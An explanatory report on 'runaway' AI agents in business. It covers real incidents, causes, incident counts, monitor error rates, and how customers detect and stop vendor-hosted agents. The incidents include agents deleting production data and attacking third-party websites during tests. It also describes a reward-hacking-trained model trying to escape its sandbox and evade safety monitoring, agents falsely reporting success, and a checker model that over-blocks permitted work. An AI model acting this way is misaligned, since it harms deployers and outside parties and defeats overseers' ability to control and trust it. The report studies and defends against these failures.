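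The October cases involved ordinary tasks that a business might give an agent. A Korean summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), mentions web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection.

In every case except the British test, the model's maker was running the agent itself or had a partner test it, so the maker could examine the transcripts and change the model. An ordinary deployer can often do neither, and the owner of a website that an agent has attacked may not know which company's model was responsible.

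### Why agents go too far

Many of these incidents began when an agent could not finish its task in the expected way. PocketOS's agent had the wrong login detail, and the accounting agent had a record it could not format. Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to "persistence", in which the model worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Persistence is also a large part of what customers pay for, since a coding agent that gave up at every error message would be useless. When an error occurs, it may be unclear whether the agent has hit a fault it should fix or a restriction it should obey.

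Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward each time it succeeds at a task, which makes the behaviour that led to the reward more likely. If cheating is the only way to pass a task, or an easier way, training rewards the cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested this effect by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could cheat. Anthropic then placed the model in simulations of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, with another language model producing the results of every action.

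The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems, including those of third parties. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. Anthropic concludes that a model that often cheats successfully in training can become willing to take long series of potentially harmful actions to complete a task.

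The experiment shows that faulty training can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to any particular incident. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its July incidents, but says they were not the only cause. The suspicion has some basis, since during a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It has also admitted that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. A deployer can't inspect any of this, so it has to judge the finished model by its behaviour.

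An obstacle becomes expensive when nothing makes the agent stop trying. The accounting agent had no effective limit on its attempts, spending or running time. Churchill argues that a spending alert would not have helped much, because it reports money already spent. He wants the system to check a budget before each paid action and refuse any action that would exceed it. He also wants agents to "fail closed", meaning that they end the task and refer the error to a person when they cannot resolve it. Churchill's company runs its own agents with such limits, so he is describing his own practice, but at about $3 a request, a limit of 200 requests would have capped the bill at roughly $600.

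Impossible tasks are a particular danger for an agent without a stopping point. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. Businesses often create impossible tasks without noticing, for example when a supplier's website goes down or a manager asks for a report on a customer whose records have been archived.

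Excess permissions turn an agent's poor decisions into losses. Churchill notes that reconciling a ledger requires reading it and, at most, proposing corrections, but the accounting agent could write directly to the billing databases. With narrower access, it would still have wasted money on requests, but it could not have disrupted transactions by changing the data. Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more access than the user it represents, though a user's own access can be broad.

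A wrong belief about the environment can make a harmful action look safe. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the test instructions led the models to believe they were in a simulation, and they later found evidence that the internet they were using was real. Anthropic's preliminary finding is "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted this evidence so that they could keep believing in the simulation. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

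Anthropic names recklessness as a separate failing because the models were willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to pass a test. Anthropic had not yet determined how far the models knew the systems were real. This affects the remedy, because better information would help a model that mistakenly believes the systems aren't real, but not one that knows they are and goes ahead.

Anthropic recommends that testers write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that discovers such a claim is false may no longer know what the boundary was. A deployer takes the same risk by writing "this is a test database" if somebody has connected the agent to the live one.

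People disagree about whether to blame the model or its surroundings. Churchill calls the accounting agent "under-specified" and says it did exactly what its builders had designed it to do. Cyera emphasises the agent's own helpfulness when it has real access, and criticises security frameworks for treating incidents without an attacker as edge cases. Anthropic partly accepts both explanations for its own incidents. Both matter, because a more cautious model still makes mistakes and a tightly restricted one can still waste money within its limits. A deployer can change an agent's permissions and budgets immediately, but it usually has to wait for someone else to change the model.

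### How often models overreach in tests

Developers measure some of these tendencies before and after releasing a model. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, are an earlier point of comparison and not a current rate, because Anthropic has since produced newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in tests set in Claude Code, the destructive rate was 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident. These tests used prefills: the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response and the model continued from there. Such tests can show how readily a model continues a harmful course of action, but a customer's agent does not normally start on one. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models but probably far too high as a forecast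 for daily use. In another test, total failures fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for the final version of Mythos Preview.

The rates from Anthropic's automated monitoring were much lower. Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%.

Small percentages can still matter at scale. If a company's agents produced a million completions a month and behaved as the monitored model did, the company could see up to 100 circumvented restrictions and up to two unauthorised data transfers each month. Most of the circumventions might do no harm, and the monitoring may have missed others. The company's tasks, tools and instructions would also probably differ somewhat from those in the monitored traffic, so its rates could differ too.

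### How common runaways are

Cyera has made the most ambitious public attempt to count runaways. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 cases of damage by agents in businesses, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an external attacker.

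The study also sorts cases by type:

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deletion and code destruction | 65 |
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards and privilege escalation | 59 |
| Service and physical disruption | 30 |
| Silent integrity failure, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposure of data and secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

These numbers add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Elsewhere, Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 as cases in corporate production environments, which is a different criterion from the absence of an attacker. Some of their examples also fit poorly, including robotaxis that stopped in the road and a leak of customer records from a Sears chatbot that they attribute partly to badly configured storage. Their entry for PocketOS describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it a month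 before they published.

The study is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the problem is growing. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more incidents even if each agent became safer, and people may have become more likely to report their own cases after a few famous ones. But the study probably misses many incidents, as Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge, because companies have little reason to publicise a leak or an embarrassing deletion they managed to repair.

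Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. About two months after publishing the count, it promoted the launch of its product Agent Guardian with a series of articles on the "helpful agent problem". That interest gives the company a reason to define the problem broadly, though it doesn't make the cases false.

Surveys can capture incidents that companies never made public. *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, which the Cloud Security Alliance produced with Token Security and published in April 2026, reported that 65% of organisations had had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous 12 months. The most common consequence was data exposure, at 61%, and 41% reported unintended actions in business processes. Token Security sells security products for the identities and credentials that agents use.

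The 41% figure for unintended actions is a closer measure of runaways than the 65% figure for cyber security incidents, which can involve an attacker. If the 41% covers only organisations that had an incident, about 27% of the whole sample experienced unintended actions. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an incident and whether an agent had caused it. Although 68% expressed high confidence in their view of what their agents were doing, they could still have missed something.

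An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, which drew 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, asked more directly about scope. In it, 53% reported that agents had exceeded their permissions, and 8% said this had never happened. The other 92% may include people who did not know whether it had happened. Zenity, which sells software for governing agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts handled the data.

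These figures don't show how likely a particular agent is to run away. Cyera's count has no denominator, because nobody knows how many agents were running during those years or how many actions they took. The surveys measure the share of organisations that answered yes, and an organisation with many agents is more likely to do so.

If each agent has the same independent chance *p* of causing an incident in a year, a company with *n* agents has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of at least one incident. Real agents are neither identical nor independent, but under this assumption the chance is about 65% both for 10 agents with a 10% risk each and for 105 agents with a 1% risk each. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline figure is therefore compatible with risks per agent that differ by a factor of ten.

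Anthropic's search for further incidents offers a possible denominator for an incident rate. After finding its fourth case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million would be misleading because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. It is also unclear what should count as one incident, since Anthropic treats attacks on one company's website over four runs as a single incident.

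A business customer would need a similar calculation for ordinary deployments, but no single company has all the data for it. The vendor may know how many tasks its agents performed and how many requests they made, while the deployer knows which results it wanted.

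## How a runaway is detected

A runaway is hard to detect because an authorised agent's harmful request looks like a valid one, as it did to Railway. A service can check the agent's identity and permissions, but logs do not record what the deployer wanted, so a wrongly merged customer record leaves the same kind of entry as a correctly merged one.

Every detection method therefore depends on a substitute for the deployer's intention, such as a spending limit, the agent's past behaviour or the wording of the user's request. Ordinary technical monitoring provides little useful information. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for supervising agents while they run, points out that such monitoring records server responses and database delays, but not the moment when an agent revises its goal or begins an unexpected series of tool calls.

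### Where the signals arise

| Source | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | The user's request, the model's output, each tool call and its result | The vendor, for a hosted agent; the deployer, for an agent on its own machines, if it keeps the record |
| Identity logs | Which account or token signed in, and when | The deployer's identity service, or the platform operator that issued the token |
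| Audit log of the target system | Which records an account read, changed or deleted | The platform operator, which shows the customer some or all of it |
| Billing | The use of paid services and its cost | Each company that charges for something |
| Complaints | Effects that people notice | The deployer's support desk, if the people affected know whom to contact |

The agent trace is the most informative source because it shows the request next to the action, but a partial trace can mislead. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond harmless requests, and found that recording shell commands was not enough. The agents also read, edit and search files through internal tools that bypass the command line. A company that logs only the commands run on its laptops could miss an agent that overwrites a file with its internal editing tool.

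An agent's closing report is a poor substitute for the trace. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate computers, compared two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's reports of success were correct 80.7% of the time, and the weaker agent's 44.9%. The stronger agent never declared failure, although it left 71 tasks unsolved, while the weaker agent declared failure 142 times.

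Identity logs can show who signed in but not why. When an agent uses its user's permissions, as Copilot does, the log may list the employee's name instead of the agent's. An agent with its own identity is easier to track, and Microsoft records these agents' sign-ins in Entra, its directory of accounts.

The target system's audit log shows what changed. For Copilot, Microsoft lists the files or messages the agent used, whether it read, created or modified them, and whether the attempt succeeded. This can show an administrator that an agent modified 400 files in an hour, but not whether anyone asked it to. Some reports measure something other than their names suggest. FSI CopilotGov warns that SharePoint's "Insights" report on agents counts newly created agents, so a spike does not prove that any agent is out of control.

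A bill adds up many small actions, so it can reveal a loop in which no single request looks odd, but not a deletion that costs nothing. Complaints can reveal almost any kind of harm, but only after it has happened, and an outsider, such as the gym customer who lost a place, may not know that an agent was involved.

### What the customer of a hosted agent can see

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files and connected applications, either on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how business customers can stream events live to their own monitoring systems in OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for such data. The customer receives no events until an administrator enters the address to send them to.

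By default, current versions send only metadata. The customer learns that a tool ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and whether the user approved it or it ran automatically. The events leave out the user's prompt, the model's response and the tool's inputs. If the agent deleted a file, the customer would see a successful tool call without the command or the file's name. The customer can therefore count the agent's actions but can't compare them with the user's request.

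A company can add the missing content for sessions that employees start in the desktop application, but not for sessions started on the web or a phone, or for scheduled tasks that run in the cloud. Scheduled tasks are the most likely to run with nobody watching.

An administrator could also easily mistake an incomplete stream for full coverage. Anthropic's servers send the events from cloud sessions, so the customer's collecting system must be reachable from the public internet at an address that meets several conditions. If the address doesn't meet them, Anthropic sends no events from cloud sessions, but the settings page still accepts the address and events from employees' computers may keep arriving.

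Customers on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve session transcripts on request, through an interface that Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes as a beta feature. Transcripts of cloud sessions include the prompts, responses, tool calls and results, but not images or the model's "thinking blocks", which contain its reasoning. Transcripts of sessions on employees' machines exist only from the time the customer switched the interface on, and Anthropic warns that earlier gaps cannot be filled later. Because somebody has to request them, transcripts are more useful for investigating a runaway than for raising an alarm. Customers on the cheaper Team plan get the event stream but not the transcripts, so neither route gives them the tool inputs of a scheduled cloud task.

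For agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the audit log records the time, the user, the resources and an identifier for the conversation, but not its text. A separate compliance tool tries to retrieve the text, and Microsoft does not log some channels at all. Microsoft lists the missing prompts and responses among the "known gaps" in a table that security teams use to search for suspicious activity.

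These defaults are defensible because prompts and files often contain confidential material, and copying them to a logging system creates another place from which they can leak. But the vendor keeps the better evidence of a runaway, even though it knows less than the deployer about what the agent was supposed to do.

### Limits, repeated steps and usual behaviour

The simplest method keeps a running total of requests, deletions or spending and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit. This works well against expensive loops. It would not have helped PocketOS, because one deletion is below any workable limit. The limit also has to be higher than the largest legitimate job and lower than the smallest harmful one, and no such limit may exist. For example, a company that removes 5,000 old records every month cannot use a simple count to notice the accidental deletion of 300 current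 ones.

A check for repeated steps compares the agent's latest actions with the ones just before them. If the agent calls the same tool with the same input and gets the same error five times, the check flags it. The check could raise an alarm within seconds if an agent were stuck on one faulty record, as the accounting agent was, long before the bill grew large. It fails when the agent rewrites its command at every attempt, because no two steps match. It can also flag harmless repetition, such as looking every minute for a file a supplier has promised to send.

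Some harmful sequences of agent actions consist of steps that are each acceptable on their own. Wang and colleagues propose rules that track a sequence through its stages. In their example, an agent's request for a bank transfer starts a 60-second period in which a manager must approve it, and the system reports a violation if no approval arrives. Someone has to anticipate each sequence and write a rule for it. The system may also miss a violation when events reach it too late and out of order. Wang and colleagues accept these misses because they consider it worse to halt legitimate work by mistake.

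Another method records which tools and data an agent normally uses, and in what volumes, then flags departures from that pattern. Wang and colleagues compare runs with the same goal, because an agent that moves from writing reports to sending invoices will behave differently even if nothing is wrong. The method has no baseline for a new agent, and it will treat an agent that has always read too many files as normal. It will also flag rare but legitimate work, such as closing the year-end accounts. Wang and colleagues report a high detection rate and few false alarms across 1,000 scenarios, but a language model generated the agents' behaviour in them, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on live systems.

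### Checking an action against the task

None of these methods uses the user's request. Qu and colleagues define an overreaching action in relation to it. If *A* is the set of actions the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, then

Overreach(*x*) = *x* is not in *A*, and *x* either changes something or reads from a location marked as sensitive.

The difficult part is *A*. If the deployer's written rules allow an agent to delete only one employee's test files, ordinary software can check each deletion against the file's location and owner. Most requests are much less specific, and vendors have begun to use a second language model to judge whether an action fits them.

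Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, run without a check by the second model.
2. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
3. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with more careful reasoning.
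4. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the second model because a plausible excuse could sway its judgement. It also withholds the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the second model cannot always identify the target. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the second model cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

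### Measured error rates

A check of this kind can miss an overreaching action or raise a false alarm about a permitted one. Anthropic first tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a newer test with one clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions.

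Two independent tests used harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with a clear aim but an unclear target or level of risk. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused those tasks in November to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The second study then added a sentence stating the exact scope of each request and had the same checkers judge the same actions again.

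| Test | Overreaching actions missed | False alarms on permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 11% | Not part of the test |
| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 81% | 32% of those the second model checked |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
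| Yang and colleagues, all three with the scope stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The 17% figure is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's history.

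Part of the gap between Anthropic's figures and those of Ji and colleagues comes from actions the second model never checked. In Ji and colleagues' test, 37% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without that check. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying file to get the same effect. Even among the actions it did check, the second model missed 70% of those it should have caught.

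The high miss rates reflect missing information at least as much as poor judgement. In a test by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of work tickets, but the answer key allowed it to remove only the user's own files, a restriction that a checker had no way to determine. Using a stronger model did not consistently help.

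The improvement with a stated scope is large but probably close to the best case. Yang and colleagues derived the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. A busy manager would not always write such a full and accurate scope. Some errors remained. In one run, Codex approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky.

A written scope also makes the agent itself less likely to overreach. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. When Qu and colleagues removed a statement of scope from otherwise identical requests, Claude Code's overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% of runs. A stated scope doesn't prevent overreach, however, because it is still only text to the model, as PocketOS's rules were.

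A deployer can also have a model check each action against a list of general rules, such as "permanently deletes data". Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 models that return a probability for each rule instead of text. Given one-sentence rules, the eight leading models detected 85–90% of hazards but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. One model, Jev 1.14, gave a false alarm on 2.5% of individual judgements. Because each action was checked against 23 rules, that rate would interrupt 44% of harmless actions if the errors were independent. The model actually interrupted 30.6%, which fell to 4.8% when each rule came with examples and counterexamples, while detection rose to 98.2%. Beno's company makes a product of this kind, and the actions in the test were synthetic.

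### Why most alerts can be false

The effect of a 0.4% false-alarm rate depends on how rare real overreach is. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one action in 10,000 is an overreach. This proportion is an assumption, though it happens to equal the upper limit Anthropic reported for circumvented restrictions in Claude Mythos Preview's monitored responses.

If agents take a million actions a day and 100 of those actions overreach, a monitor with a 17% miss rate catches 83 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 999,900 actions, it raises about 4,000 false alerts. Only 83 of its roughly 4,083 alerts, or about 2%, are then real.

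If *p* is the share of actions that overreach, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The next table uses Anthropic's error rates and varies only *p*.

| Share of actions that overreach | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
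| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

When agents overreach less often, a larger share of alerts are false. If *p*, the share of actions that overreach, were one in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a fiftieth of the present figure, before half the alerts were real. Benchmarks cannot provide the right value of *p*. Qu and colleagues found overreach in 0.2–27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model, but they designed their scenarios to encourage overreach and counted whole runs instead of single actions.

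Security teams have long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks.

### Automatic blocking and human review

Reviewing all 4,083 alerts by hand at two minutes each would take 136 hours a day, or 17 people working eight-hour shifts. About 98% of the alerts would be harmless.

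People also often fail to reject dangerous commands. In Anthropic's August study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and received permission requests, one of which in each session contained a planted dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

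Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live system. But Anthropic's real users approve 97% of such requests, so they are not very selective either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that reviewers often disagree about what is risky, with only moderate agreement on 125 actions (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). It also shows that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can eventually make the system less safe.

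False alarms are much less of a problem for automatic blocking than for human review. In the example, automatic blocking would wrongly stop one harmless action in 250, and each time the agent would usually lose one attempt and find another route. A program can act on alerts that are useless to a reviewer because they are wrong 98% of the time, since it responds immediately and a mistaken block usually does little harm. Blocking an action before it runs is also the only response fast enough to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

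Blocking can also cause problems. An agent stopped halfway through a series of changes may leave a system in an inconsistent state, and a persistent agent may find a route that the check does not cover. A check that blocks too readily makes the agent useless. Yang and colleagues saw excessive blocking when they replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused to give any verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

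Human attention is probably best spent on a few important decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A deployer could block suspicious actions automatically and reserve human approval for plans and irreversible steps, such as deleting a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

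The other 17 overreaching actions a day produce no alert for a reviewer to check, so the deployer can discover them only from another source, such as the target system's audit log or a complaint.

### How long real incidents went unnoticed

Deletions that stop a service are usually noticed quickly. Crane alerted Railway's staff within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, without any special monitoring, because the company's product had stopped working. The Claude Code user who lost much of a Windows drive had left the agent alone for about 40 minutes.

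A loop can continue until someone checks the spending. The accounting agent ran up its bill in less than an hour, while the agent that made 2.3 million cheap requests kept running over a weekend.

Intrusions into other organisations' systems have taken much longer to detect. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* says that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July happened in April, about three months before anyone found it. Anthropic found all three in its own records. It reached two of the three organisations that the models had compromised, and neither had noticed anything. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, may have gone undetected for even longer, since it involved an early version of a model that PocketOS was already using in April.

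The delay occurred because Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. A small sample is likely to miss any particular transcript. Anthropic has since added a check to its own cyber tests that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

These intrusions did not interrupt the work of the company running the agent, and the victims did not know they had anything to report. A business whose agent quietly changes a supplier's records could be in the same position. Forrester adds that three months is longer than many companies keep their logs, so the record may be gone by the time someone asks what the agent did.

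## How a customer stops an agent that a vendor runs

When a program misbehaves, an administrator usually starts by disconnecting the machine it runs on from the network, so that nothing on it can reach other systems. This works for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, although other systems may still carry out commands they have already accepted. It does not work when the agent runs on the vendor's servers, because the agent's requests usually go from the vendor's data centre to the email system or database without crossing the customer's network. If the customer disconnects the laptop of the employee who started the task, the agent keeps running and the employee can no longer watch it.

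The customer controls the agent's access to the customer's own accounts and data. Nakash (2026), in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, therefore advises responders to "contain the identity, not the host", where the identity is the account or credential the agent uses. Nakash's company, Reco, sells security software for agents, but the advice follows from the fact that the agent runs on its vendor's systems.

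The table lists the main ways to stop a vendor-hosted agent, roughly from the narrowest to the widest.

| Stop | Who can act | How fast | What may keep running | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or block in the vendor's console | The deployer's administrator for that product | Depends on the product | Scheduled runs, queued jobs, sub-agents | Everyone's use of that agent |
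| Disable the agent's identity | The deployer's identity administrator, or the agent's owner | New tokens stop; old ones can last 90 minutes | Requests made with existing tokens or separate keys | Every task that uses the identity |
| Revoke tokens and grants | The deployer, or the company that issued them | Seconds to 15 minutes where fast revocation works | API keys, sessions that applications issued, copied credentials | Other automation that shares the grant |
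| Block at a gateway or network exit | The deployer's network team | At once, for traffic that passes through it | Traffic that goes directly from the vendor to another cloud service | Other tools behind the same gateway |
| Freeze the target system | Its administrator, or the platform operator | As soon as the system refuses changes | The agent's work in other systems | Work by staff and customers |
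| Ask the vendor to halt the agent | The vendor | Minutes to days | Copied credentials, jobs in other companies' systems | Possibly the service to all customers |

### Pausing the agent

In Microsoft's products, buttons with similar names have different effects. "Block" in the Microsoft 365 admin center stops people in the organisation from using an agent. For an agent built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, the block applies in Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 applications. For an agent built in SharePoint or in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, it applies only in Copilot Chat. A blocked Foundry agent keeps its computing capacity and still works through its other connections.

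A block is therefore a weak remedy for an agent that runs without a user, such as one that starts on a schedule or when an email arrives. The steps for agent runaway in the FSI CopilotGov playbook are to remove the agent from all user assignments, check the budget caps and assess the effects on other systems. The playbook mentions revoking the agent's permissions only under "unauthorised actions". A firm that followed only the runaway steps could hide a looping agent from its staff while the loop continued.

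Foundry also has a "Stop" action, which removes the agent's computing capacity and makes it unavailable everywhere. Microsoft recommends it over deletion because an administrator can start the agent again later. It works only on published agents, though an administrator can still delete an unpublished one. Stopping an agent that serves several organisations cuts off all of them.

Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel work it has already handed to other systems. A queued email will still go out, and a database export that the agent started will probably finish. A sub-agent on another platform may continue its part of the task. The customer has to find and cancel each of these separately.

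Microsoft says Agent 365's registry can list some agents from other companies, such as Manus and Genspark. A listing helps the customer find an agent but does not give the customer control of the other company's servers. To stop one of these agents, the customer has to use the other company's console or cut off the agent's access.

### Disabling the identity and revoking its tokens

An agent that uses Microsoft services gets its access tokens from Entra, the directory of accounts. It presents a token with each request and requests a new one from Entra when the old one expires. If an administrator disables the agent's identity, Entra stops issuing tokens to it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that disabling an identity leaves it and its records in place, so the customer can restore it after an investigation.

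A customer can stop an agent that a vendor runs without affecting the vendor's other customers. The vendor's template for an agent, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, holds the credentials and can serve many organisations. But each identity created from it exists in only one customer's directory and, as Microsoft explains, can get tokens only there. If several agents built from the same blueprint are misbehaving, a customer can also disable the blueprint in its own directory.

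Tokens the agent already has are a harder problem. The service that receives a token checks Entra's digital signature, the expiry time and the listed permissions, but it normally doesn't check with Entra for changes made since the token was issued. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), on the security firm ERNW's blog Insinuator, concludes that a token can therefore keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator acts.

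Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Entra notifies participating services, which then reject the account's tokens without waiting for them to expire. Insinuator measured how long this took for four services by sending each one a request every ten seconds until it refused.

| Situation | Delay |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams, with fast revocation | Mostly 10–40 seconds |
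| Microsoft Graph, the interface to many Microsoft 365 services, with fast revocation | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Exchange Online, with fast revocation | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Longest delay Microsoft warns of for fast revocation | 15 minutes |
| Ordinary access token, without fast revocation | Up to 60–90 minutes |
| Change to an access policy or group membership | Up to a day |

Insinuator repeated each test only three times, so its measurements are a rough guide, and they concern events on user accounts. Microsoft gives the 15-minute and one-day figures and attributes the longer delay to copying policy changes from Entra to services such as Exchange. An administrator can also revoke the user's sessions to make a changed policy apply immediately.

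Coverage is a bigger limitation than speed. Insinuator checked 740 Microsoft services and other resources and found support for fast revocation in 33. It found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which creates and deletes cloud resources, or in Azure Storage. An agent deleting a company's cloud storage through either service could continue until its token expired. Even where a service supports fast revocation, the software requesting the token has to ask for the right type, and some of Microsoft's own programs do not.

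An agent that signs in as itself is harder to stop quickly than one that uses a user's account. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, fast revocation for software identities applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph by a company's in-house applications, and their developers must opt in. An agent bought from another firm is not covered, so a customer should plan for its tokens to work until they expire unless a test shows otherwise.

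An administrator can also mark a qualifying software identity as compromised. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the command and confirms that it triggers fast revocation only if the tokens support it.

Fast revocation can also lengthen the delay. Microsoft allows tokens that support it to last up to 28 hours because a warning from Entra is expected to end them sooner. In Insinuator's sample, only seven of the 33 resources that support fast revocation issued such long tokens. But removing a role or a group membership doesn't trigger a warning, so an agent that loses only some of its permissions may keep using them until its token expires. It is safer to disable the agent's identity first and adjust its permissions afterwards. Insinuator also found that setting any required sign-in frequency returns the maximum token lifetime to 60–90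 minutes.

### Which identity to switch off

A customer can switch off the wrong identity, because an agent may use Microsoft services on behalf of a signed-in user, as itself, or through its own user account, with a mailbox like an employee's. Microsoft applies separate access policies to each. Neither a policy that blocks agent identities nor one aimed at "all users" blocks the agents' own user accounts. When an agent works on behalf of an employee, the policy has to target the employee.

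Microsoft provides three policy templates that together can block all agents in an organisation. They block agent identities, agents' user accounts, and people who try to sign in to agents. Microsoft recommends first creating the policies in "report-only" mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it. This is sensible, but someone has to remember to switch them on during an incident. Because Entra applies the policies when it issues or renews a token, they don't necessarily affect tokens that agents already hold.

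Some access doesn't depend on Entra. An API key for a payment service works until that service cancels it, so disabling the agent in Entra has no effect on the key. Some applications also start their own session after a user signs in through Entra, and only the application, not Microsoft, can cancel that session directly. PocketOS's agent used a Railway token, which PocketOS or Railway would have had to cancel.

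The same agent may also have several grants, which are permissions that different employees gave it by clicking "Allow". Nakash notes that revoking one grant out of 40 leaves 39 open. He also warns that access can resume after an incomplete revocation, and advises responders to check that the revocation worked. A simple way to check is to watch the target system's log for further accepted requests from the agent.

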